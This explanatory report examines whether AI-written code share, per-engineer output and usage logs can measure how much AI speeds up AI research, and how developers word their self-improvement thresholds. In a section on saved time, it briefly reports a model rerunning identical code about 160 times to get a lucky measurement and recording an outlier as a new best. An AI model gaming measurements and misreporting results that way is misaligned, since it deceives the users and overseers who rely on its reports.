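# Code share and usage data as measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

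## What the data is meant to show

Companies that build large AI models also use them in-house. Engineers have the models write code, researchers use them to run experiments and read the results, and software records much of this work. A company can use these records to calculate its code share, the fraction of new code that it attributes to AI. The count usually covers the lines merged, or added to the shared codebase, in some period. The company can also count how much code each engineer merges and how often people have to correct the model. These figures are of interest because they seem relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI development, and by how much.

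Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Yet Anthropic continued to report that its models had not doubled the pace of its research. It had already reached that conclusion in April, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model. After publishing the 80% figure, it repeated the judgment for another model, Claude Opus 5. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

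METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before and that most of the acceleration was due to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier Anthropic had written that its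 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

A model can write four fifths of a company's code while the company denies that AI has doubled the pace of its work. When the company changes its mind, it cites reasons other than the share of code AI writes. The steps between writing code and producing a better model explain why.

### What AI research consists of

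*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes most of the coding and the work on datasets. They run the experiments, which may only require starting a program or may involve spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Anthropic divides the work more coarsely into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next).

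It is uncertain how much of this is code. In a calculation that starts from Anthropic's output figures, Thomas Kwa assumes, without a measurement, that work other than coding took up half of researchers' time before the speedup. Kwa needs some such number to get an upper limit on the gain from faster coding.

The amount of code is also a poor guide to how much a piece of work matters. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer had Claude investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The fix would barely add to a count of merged lines, but Anthropic estimates that the work would have taken a person two to three days.

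Code share also covers the part of the work at which the models are strongest. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. Chan and colleagues similarly criticize public benchmarks for mainly testing software engineering and neglecting the generation and ranking of research ideas.

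### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much more people accomplish with AI than the same people would without it. Nobody can observe what those people would have done on the same projects without AI, which is called the counterfactual, so every estimate of uplift includes an inference, or a guess, about the counterfactual.

Usage records can mislead when engineers choose which tasks to give AI. Suppose a team fixes 20 bugs with AI, averaging two hours each, and 20 by hand, averaging four. Going by the records, AI doubles the team's speed. But if the engineers gave AI the easy bugs, which would have taken two and a half hours each by hand, the true speedup on those bugs is only 1.25. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the use of AI and the output, and so distorts the comparison between work done with and without AI. If the engineers had instead given AI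 the hardest bugs, the records would have understated the speedup, possibly enough to make a useful tool look worthless.

The team's records are observational data, meaning they come from ordinary work in which people choose when and how to use AI. In a randomized trial, the team would instead toss a coin for each bug to decide whether to use AI. Over enough bugs, the two groups would have about the same mix of easy and hard ones. They would also have about the same mix of factors nobody recorded, which is the main advantage of randomizing. Any difference in results between the groups would then be the effect of AI plus some chance variation, which shrinks as the number of bugs grows.

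A company can also ask its staff how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The question was well put because it fixed both the projects and the baseline, but respondents had to imagine the baseline, and Anthropic itself expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had more basic doubts about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

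AI also changes which work people take on, which makes it even harder to estimate what would have happened without it. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. If that is right, the bugs would have remained without Claude, and the gain is the value of the fixes to the company, whether large or small, rather than four years of saved labor.

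### From use to progress

Inferring the pace of AI progress from a company's records takes four steps: from AI use to code written, from code written to time saved, from time saved to valuable output, and from valuable output to the pace of AI progress. Each step needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the step before it.

Estimating how much code AI use produces is mostly a matter of deciding which lines came from the model. It is harder to estimate how much time that code saves, because a line is not a fixed amount of work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer's daily output of merged code had reached eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also reports that human review has become a new bottleneck, so some of the hours that people save on writing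 code may go to checking it.

Saved time may not lead to anything useful. Anthropic writes that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which a user asked the model to optimise a program's performance. At the end of that work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best. These experiments would appear as heavy use in a usage log.

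Anthropic's supporting reasons for its April verdict included the last link, from valuable output to faster progress. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview gave them an uplift of about four times (the geometric mean of their answers). The company nonetheless estimated a progress multiplier (the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it) of less than two, because research depends on computing power as well as people. Promising ideas still have to be tested at scale, and faster staff do not make the chips faster. Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger than it observed to double overall progress in this way. That estimate rests on assumptions about how much progress responds to researchers' output, and the later finding of an actual doubling gives some reason to doubt that so much uplift is needed. But METR's figures also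 show a wide gap between reported uplift and progress. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

The 80% code share is compatible with the verdict on acceleration because it measures a step near the start of the chain, while the verdict concerns the end. A low code share would not have ruled out acceleration, since a model might contribute a great deal through a few well-chosen changes or through advice that never enters the codebase.

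### Why developers want the number

Developers worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that better AI speeds up the work further. Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme, so it needs a measure that changes at that stage.

Anthropic used to rely partly on tests for this evidence. It gave each new model a set of automated research tasks, and a model that failed them evidently lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all of them, and the company concluded that the tasks could no longer provide evidence that a model was below the dangerous level of capability. The main reason Anthropic gave for its April verdict was instead that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to being able to replace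 them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgment, and Anthropic conceded that its basis was hard to explain to others. A number drawn from logs would be easier to show and to check.

Outsiders also want the number. Chan and colleagues point out that policymakers have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and that companies need to know whether human review keeps up with what the models produce. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to develop more capable ones). Such limits seem hard to enforce without an agreed way to tell how much of the improvement comes from the AI.

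### How the thresholds are worded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the fullest definition. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, either of two conditions is enough. One is that the models could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has two parts:

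- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

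Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 81, so a doubled rate means a factor of 81 in a single year, not 18. Anthropic also warns in the policy that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs need not double the rate of progress. The first wording of the third edition, from February 2026, was ambiguous on this point, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed this out.

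OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, so this level measures uplift relative to what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or an observed speedup in which a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has separate levels for ability and observed acceleration. One covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The other covers models whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

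Google DeepMind's acceleration level and the second route to OpenAI's Critical level describe observed outcomes, so a developer can confirm them only after progress has sped up. The levels about substitution and automation describe what a model could do. Anthropic's threshold includes the words "or expect", which let the company act on a forecast, as it did in November. None of the three companies defines its threshold by lines of code.

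### Why a trial is hard to run

A randomized trial would deal with confounding directly. Chan and colleagues include trials comparing people with and without AI among their proposed metrics, but note that these take significantly more effort than surveys or automated tests. Trials inside a leading laboratory before a model's release face further obstacles.

Few people do the work that sets the pace of AI research. Anthropic's survey on the strengths and weaknesses of Mythos Preview had 18 participants. Staff report widely varying individual gains, so a trial with groups of that size could easily miss a real effect or find one that isn't there. Randomizing tasks instead of people gives more cases, but research projects run for weeks or months and depend on one another, so a researcher working without AI may still be using a colleague's AI-written tools. A trial would also have little time.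 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its system card six weeks later, on 7 April. It often takes longer than that to tell whether a project was worth doing.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from running the trial themselves or checking it properly afterwards. Anthropic gave METR access to much of its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

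A controlled trial also requires some researchers to work without the tool. Amodei called a delay of six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the model multiplies what a researcher gets done, every week a researcher spends in the control group slows the company's work considerably, and the larger the effect, the less willing a company will be to run the trial.

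## How the share of AI-written code is counted

Calculating code share is much easier than running a trial, but it requires deciding which code to count in total (the denominator) and how much of that code to credit to AI (the numerator). Companies make these choices differently and often publish the percentage without explaining how they calculated it.

### One week of code, counted three ways

Suppose a small team adds 10,000 lines to its company's codebase in a week. AI wrote 5,000 of these lines, which the engineers merged almost unchanged. AI also drafted 1,400 lines that the engineers largely rewrote, and the engineers typed 1,600 lines themselves. The other 2,000 lines are in files that ordinary software generated automatically, such as lock files, which list the exact version of every library a program uses. AI also wrote 24,000 lines of scripts and experimental code that the team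 ran once or twice and never merged.

| What the team counts | Lines credited to AI | All lines counted | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines, with rewritten lines credited to people | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines without generated files, with rewritten lines credited to AI | 6,400 | 8,000 | 80% |
| The same, plus scripts and experimental code | 30,400 | 32,000 | 95% |

The engineers typed the same 1,600 lines in every row. Leaving out the generated files raises AI's share from 50% to 62.5%, and crediting AI with the rewritten lines raises it to 80%. Including the scripts accounts for the rest of the increase. They are probably the least valuable code per line, but they make up three quarters of the code in the last row.

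The share also depends on the unit counted. If the lines that engineers typed were twice as long as the AI's, counting characters instead of lines would reduce the 80% to 67%. The team could also count pull requests, which are proposed changes that usually go through review before being merged. If 38 of the week's 40 pull requests contained some AI-written code, the team could say that 95% of its pull requests were AI-assisted, however little of each one the AI wrote. None of these counts include deleted lines, so an engineer who spent the week removing obsolete code would not affect the result.

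### Attribution by the coding tool

The most direct way to find out which lines came from AI is to use the coding tool's own records. Anthropic offers customers a system that does this for Claude Code, its coding agent (a program in which Claude edits files and runs commands itself). According to the product's documentation, when a team merges a pull request, the software extracts the lines that the pull request added. It then finds Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it, and compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions. The comparison ignores differences in spacing, capital letters and quotation marks.

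The software credits Claude with code it wrote unless developers have changed that code by more than 20%. If someone corrects one wrong number in a formula, the line still counts as AI-written, even though the correction may have been the only part that took any thought.

The software ignores empty lines and lines that contain only brackets or a few characters. It also skips lines of more than 1,000 characters, which are probably machine-made, and files that other programs generate, such as lock files, build output and recorded test data.

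Anthropic calls these metrics deliberately conservative and says they underestimate Claude Code's impact. That is reasonable for the numerator, because the software misses code from sessions that ended more than three weeks before the merge. It would also miss code that a developer copied from an ordinary chat window or produced with a competitor's tool. But excluding generated files shrinks the denominator, which raises the share.

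The same dashboard reports the percentage of pull requests that involved Claude Code, and it counts any pull request with at least one matched line. If every pull request had 50 lines and one of them was matched, the dashboard would report 100% of pull requests but 2% of lines.

Some counts include lines as soon as a user accepts the model's edits during a session, before the code is merged. These counts are a poor guide to what ends up in the codebase, because they include lines the user later deletes. An engineer could accept 200 lines while creating a 10-line pull request, according to *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from Swarmia, which sells software for tracking engineering work.

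### The dispute over Anthropic's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim, saying it was true for many teams but "not uniformly". News articles reported the broader claim.

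Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes the broader version of the claim. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% on average across the company. If all code of any use was counted, including scripts that someone ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood thought most people would take the claim to mean merged code, so it judged the prediction wrong.

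Redwood's 50% figure was an informed guess based on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations, including some with Anthropic employees, rather than on Anthropic's logs. But Redwood correctly identified the ambiguity, since Anthropic later drew the same distinction between merged code and scripts.

Redwood also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they submit, so a count of merged code should not include much low-value code. This objection has some force for merged code but much less for scripts and experiments, which often go without review and which brought the 2025 figure close to 90%.

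Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more official, such as a system card, and to specify what it included. The figures Anthropic published in January 2026 were still imprecise. *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the tracking system, put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across teams. That share could include code that Claude Code helped with but didn't write, and the wide range could reflect differences between teams or uncertainty about the average.

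That same month, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, while a company spokesperson put the share at 70–90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Cherny had not written any code by hand for more than two months, and Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code, so his higher estimate may reflect the part of the company he knew best.

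### Anthropic's 80% and its footnote

The figure of more than 80% for May 2026 has a clearer definition. It is the share of lines merged to production (the code that runs the company's products and systems) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders had been giving a higher figure, 90% or more, because their estimate included scripts and experimental code. For example, the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*.

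The footnote gives two more reasons why the 80% figure is low. The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, so it counts some of Claude's code as someone else's. The lines not attributed to Claude also include automatically generated code, which no person typed either. The dashboard that Anthropic sells, by contrast, excludes generated files.

Anthropic does not give the size of either effect, but both could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose Anthropic attributes 820 of 1,000 merged lines to Claude, and automatic generators produced 100 of the others. Without the generated lines, Claude's share is 820 out of 900, or 91%. If the system also missed 30 lines that Claude wrote, the share is 850 out of 900, or 94%. The way Anthropic treats merged code could therefore explain the whole difference between "more than 80%" and "90% or more", even if no scripts were counted.

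The leaders' estimate of over 90% is easy to confuse with the figure of more than 80% for the production codebase. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) has the first in its headline and the second in the article.

In the autumn, Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a single change or a set of changes. The company also does not explain how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing.

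A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so this figure deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast. But it is less precise than the May figure. If contributions are merged lines, Claude's share rose by up to about ten percentage points over the summer, and Amodei's prediction of 90% came true for Anthropic as a whole up to a year late. If they are pull requests or some other unit, the two figures are not comparable.

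The remaining 10% is also an unreliable measure of how much code people typed. According to the amended prospectus quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One tenth of that is about 4.5 times an engineer's daily output in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the code. Engineers who now mostly direct and review the model are surely not typing four times as much as they used to. Either Claude's true share was well above 90%, or most of the remainder consists of generated files and lines that the system failed to attribute.

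### Google, OpenAI and others

Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Google says human developers review this code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that the figure is subject to engineers' approval. It is still unclear whether Google counts lines or something else, and whether a line still counts as AI-generated after a reviewer changes it.

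The share also doesn't measure how much of the work AI did on each change. An engineer who accepts an AI's completion of a half-typed line has already done much of the thinking, whereas an agent may plan and write a whole change. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a shift from engineers who prompt an AI to engineers who supervise teams of autonomous agents. The rise from 25% to 75% therefore probably understates how much more of the work AI was doing.

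OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage was not. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) explains that this could mean AI writes 80% of the lines that go into the codebase, or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work. An AI suggestion that an engineer completely rewrites would count only under the second meaning. Brockman's added remark fits the second meaning better, because code without AI is hard to find only if any involvement counts.

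OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produces 99.8% of the weekly output tokens generated within OpenAI. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model produces text, so this is a share of what AI models write, in both code and prose. It is easy to mistake for the share of code written by AI. It excludes code that people type, so it would be the same if OpenAI's engineers still wrote half of their code by hand.

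Outside the AI laboratories, definitions vary at least as much. Thubron collected figures from a dozen or so companies and warned that they were not always comparable, because some cover new code and others cover shipped code or AI-assisted work. The payments company Chime reported that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share at 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. If that share counts code from before AI tools existed, it will rise slowly even at a company where AI writes nearly all the new code. If a company with ten million old lines adds one million in a year, all written by AI, then AI's share is 100% of the new code but 9% of the whole codebase.

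The shares also become less informative as they approach 100%. Anthropic's share could rise by at most 20 percentage points after May 2026, regardless of how the amount or difficulty of Claude's work changed. In October 2026 Pichai said the percentage was no longer a meaningful measure because AI influences nearly every line Google ships, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Google now looks at engineers' productivity, the scale of their projects and the quality of the code instead.

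### Markers and classifiers

Researchers who cannot see a company's logs have to rely on the code itself or on what developers tell them. The simplest evidence is a marker left by the coding agent. Some agents submit changes through their own accounts, and others add a note to the commit (a saved set of changes in a project's history). Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, an entry in an index of coding agents, credits Codex with 5.1 million pull requests as of 9 June 2026 on public GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

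Amplifying treats such counts as exact when an agent works through its own account. When the count has to rely on notes that the agent adds, it is an estimate that can vary by 30–40% between measurements. Both counts are minimums, because agents can write code that carries no marker. Markers also show only that an agent took part in a change, not how many of the lines it wrote. Public GitHub does not include the private codebases in which AI companies do their research.

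A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can look for AI code that carries no marker. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one on Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each perform one task. For human examples, they mainly used functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. Because the two versions did roughly the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject.

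The researchers applied the classifier only to functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. Small edits therefore never entered the count, whoever made them. They also corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which would otherwise bias the result:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the fraction of human-written functions that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI-written functions that it correctly flags. Suppose the classifier flags 35% of all functions, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The corrected share is then (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 31%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates, which the researchers measured on their own test examples. If people working on real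 projects have come to write code more like the models' since 2018, the actual false alarm rate is higher than the measured one and the corrected share is too high.

The version of Daniotti (2026) published in *Science* covers 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions by developers in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. Given one human-written and one AI-written function from the test set, the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, though retraining it on the newer models' code helped.

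At the start of 2025, Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was still in the low single digits. If both that figure and the 29% are right, a leading AI company was using a far smaller share of AI code than the average American contributor to open-source Python projects, which seems unlikely. Before Claude Code, engineers mostly copied snippets from a chat window into their editor. A classifier can recognise such code by its style, but a system that relies on the tool's records could easily miss it. Anthropic's figure for that period is therefore probably too low, and some of the later increase may come from better records. The classifier may also overcount, or Anthropic's code may have been harder for the models of the time than typical open-source Python.

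Daniotti and co-authors are somewhat reassured that their estimate is similar to the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. But companies count AI-written code so differently that the agreement may be partly due to chance.

The study also compared the same developers over time and found that a rise from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits. The increase came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Newcomers used AI for more of their code (37%, against 27% for the most experienced), yet the researchers found no significant increase in their output. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make these estimates too low.

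### Developers' own estimates

The remaining method is to survey developers. Each quarter DX, a company that measures developer productivity, asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports an average of 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. Among people who used AI tools daily, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8%. DX had expected a larger increase after much better models were released in late 2025, and suggests that most teams had not yet adapted the way they work to these models.

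Few developers count their lines of code, so these answers are based on memory and impression. DX plans to compare them with an automatic measure based on records of code changes.

DX also averages over people instead of lines. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them from AI, and another merges 100 lines, 10% of them from AI. The average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the code. OpenAI's token data has the same effect. Codex accounts for more than 85% of output tokens for the average employee but 99.8% of the total, because Codex users produce far more tokens than their colleagues. If heavy users of AI also merge the most code, DX's 27.4% understates the share of lines. This could explain part of the gap between the industry average and AI companies' figures, though engineers at those companies presumably also use AI much more.

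Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. EconoTimes reports that the software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals what share of code AI "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025, and the average answer was 42%. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, separated AI-generated code from AI-assisted code in a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. According to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, respondents attributed on average 47% of their code at work in the previous month to AI agents alone, 38% to themselves with AI's help and 27% to themselves without it.

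These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. Scaled to total 100%, they become about 42%, 34% and 24%. One could use the same answers to report that AI writes 42% of developers' code, or that it writes or helps to write 76%.

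## What code counts and usage logs say about time saved

Redwood Research points out that there is no known way to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speedup for engineers. The conversion depends on how much of the week engineers used to spend coding, how much faster the AI's part now gets done, and how much extra work the AI creates. Two companies with the same code share could differ widely on all of these.

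### From a code share to a speedup

Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of the week coding and 60% on other work, such as planning and meetings. AI now writes 80% of the lines, and those lines take a tenth of the time they took by hand. For simplicity, assume that every line used to take equally long and that the engineer does the same work as before.

The lines that AI now writes used to take 80% of the coding time, or 32% of the week. They now take 3.2% of the week. Writing the remaining lines by hand still takes 8%, and other work still takes 60%. The engineer therefore finishes the old week's work in 71.2% of a week, a speedup of 1 / 0.712, or 1.40 times.

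The general formula is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k + r)

p is the share of the old week spent on work that AI now does, k is how many times faster that work now goes, and r is the extra work that AI creates, also as a share of the old week. Without r, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

If checking the AI's code takes an extra 10% of the old week, the total rises to 81.2% and the speedup falls to 1.23. If checking takes 28.8%, the engineer saves no time, even though AI still writes 80% of the code.

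A faster model would not help this engineer much. Even if the AI's lines took no time, the speedup would be only 1.47, because 68% of the old week's work would remain. The share of the job that was coding to begin with matters more. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their week writing and maintaining code. With that figure, the speedup before any extra checking is 1.20. If coding takes half the week, as Thomas Kwa assumes for AI researchers, it is 1.56.

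The speedup also depends on which lines AI writes. If AI writes the easy ones, they could make up 80% of the lines but only half of the coding time. The speedup in the original example would then be 1.22 instead of 1.40.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But when coding becomes cheaper, engineers may choose to do more of it. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) gives a formula that allows for this:

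gain = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

In this formula, s is the share of time that used to go into the work AI speeds up, and β is how many times faster that work now goes. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When ε is zero, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

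In the example, coding as a whole is now about 3.6 times faster, since it takes 11.2% of the old week instead of 40%. The gain is 1.40 with an elasticity of zero, 1.66 with an elasticity of one (where the formula approaches β^s) and 2.03 with an elasticity of two. Amdahl's law, the zero-elasticity case, is therefore the cautious choice, as long as engineers write extra code only when it is worth their time.

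### An 80% share with almost no gain

AI can write 80% of a team's code without speeding up any of the team's old work. Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours a week writing 1,000 lines by hand. After getting access to AI, the engineer still does this, and spends one more hour a week having AI produce 4,000 lines of dashboards and small tools. AI now writes 80% of the engineer's code, and the engineer's weekly output has grown fivefold, to 5,000 lines.

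The gain from using AI to build the dashboards is their value to the team, which could be little more than that of the hour they took. Writing the 4,000 lines at the engineer's old pace would have taken 64 hours, but nobody would have paid an engineer to do that, so AI did not save 63 hours of labor.

Redwood also argues that the AI share of merged lines can overstate the speedup because staff at an AI company may use the model as much as possible, even on tasks where it saves no time, to learn how to get the most out of it or to test their own product. Redwood still thinks the share is worth tracking because it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the total speedup.

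Figures for coders in general suggest that much of the extra code never becomes extra software. Coders created or edited almost 300% more files, but they submitted 150% more work for review and put out only 30% more full software releases, and downloads did not increase. John Burn-Murdoch published these figures in the Financial Times, and DeLong quotes them in *Programmer "Productivity"*. Downloads also depend on demand, so they are a harsh test. But the difference between files and releases is hard to explain if each new file is worth as much as an old one.

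### Eight times as much code per engineer

A count of code per person at least shows whether output has grown, which AI's share of the code does not. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but it gives two baselines. *When AI builds itself* uses 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the main text.

These baselines differ because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. If it averaged 1.75 times the 2024 level in 2025, the average for 2021–2025 would be 1.15 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average would be 9.2 times the 2024 level. The inconsistency is therefore small compared with the other uncertainties.

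It is less clear whose output grew eightfold. Anthropic refers to the typical engineer, but according to Kwa (2026) the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few heavy users can raise this average a lot. If nine engineers merge three times as much code as before and the tenth merges 53 times as much, the average is eight.

A change in who contributes code may also hide some of the gain. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that managers at the company now make twice as many commits and that other non-engineers increasingly write code. If these people write less code than full-time engineers, including them lowers the average per contributor.

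Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, but still reads it as a sign of acceleration for three reasons. It says it does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have no direct incentive to inflate the count. The increase also fits staff's own impression that they produce several times as much as they would without AI. Finally, the timing matches changes in what the models could do, since output began to climb when Claude started running code itself and climbed faster when models began to work alone for longer.

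The timing is good evidence that Claude caused the rise in lines, but the timing would be the same if Claude simply wrote longer code. Code quality matters more here. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. According to Inc. Russia, the company acknowledged in October that more code does not guarantee better quality or more business value, but said it had found no signs that quality was getting worse.

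### What eightfold output could mean for researchers

Kwa, who works at METR, tried to convert the eightfold figure into serial labor acceleration, which is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that each line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest model, the acceleration is the growth in code raised to the power of the coding share, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

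This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the two substitute poorly, researchers whose coding speeds up will move their time to other tasks, so coding must have become more than eight times faster for total output to grow eightfold. If the two substitute well, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The faster coding in the first case and the higher value of extra code in the second happen to have nearly the same effect on total output.

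That happens only when code output has grown by about seven or eight times. By the third quarter of 2026, output per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The last column of the table applies Kwa's formulas to that figure.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup implied by 8× code | Share of time now spent coding | Acceleration at 8× code | Acceleration at 45× code |
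|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
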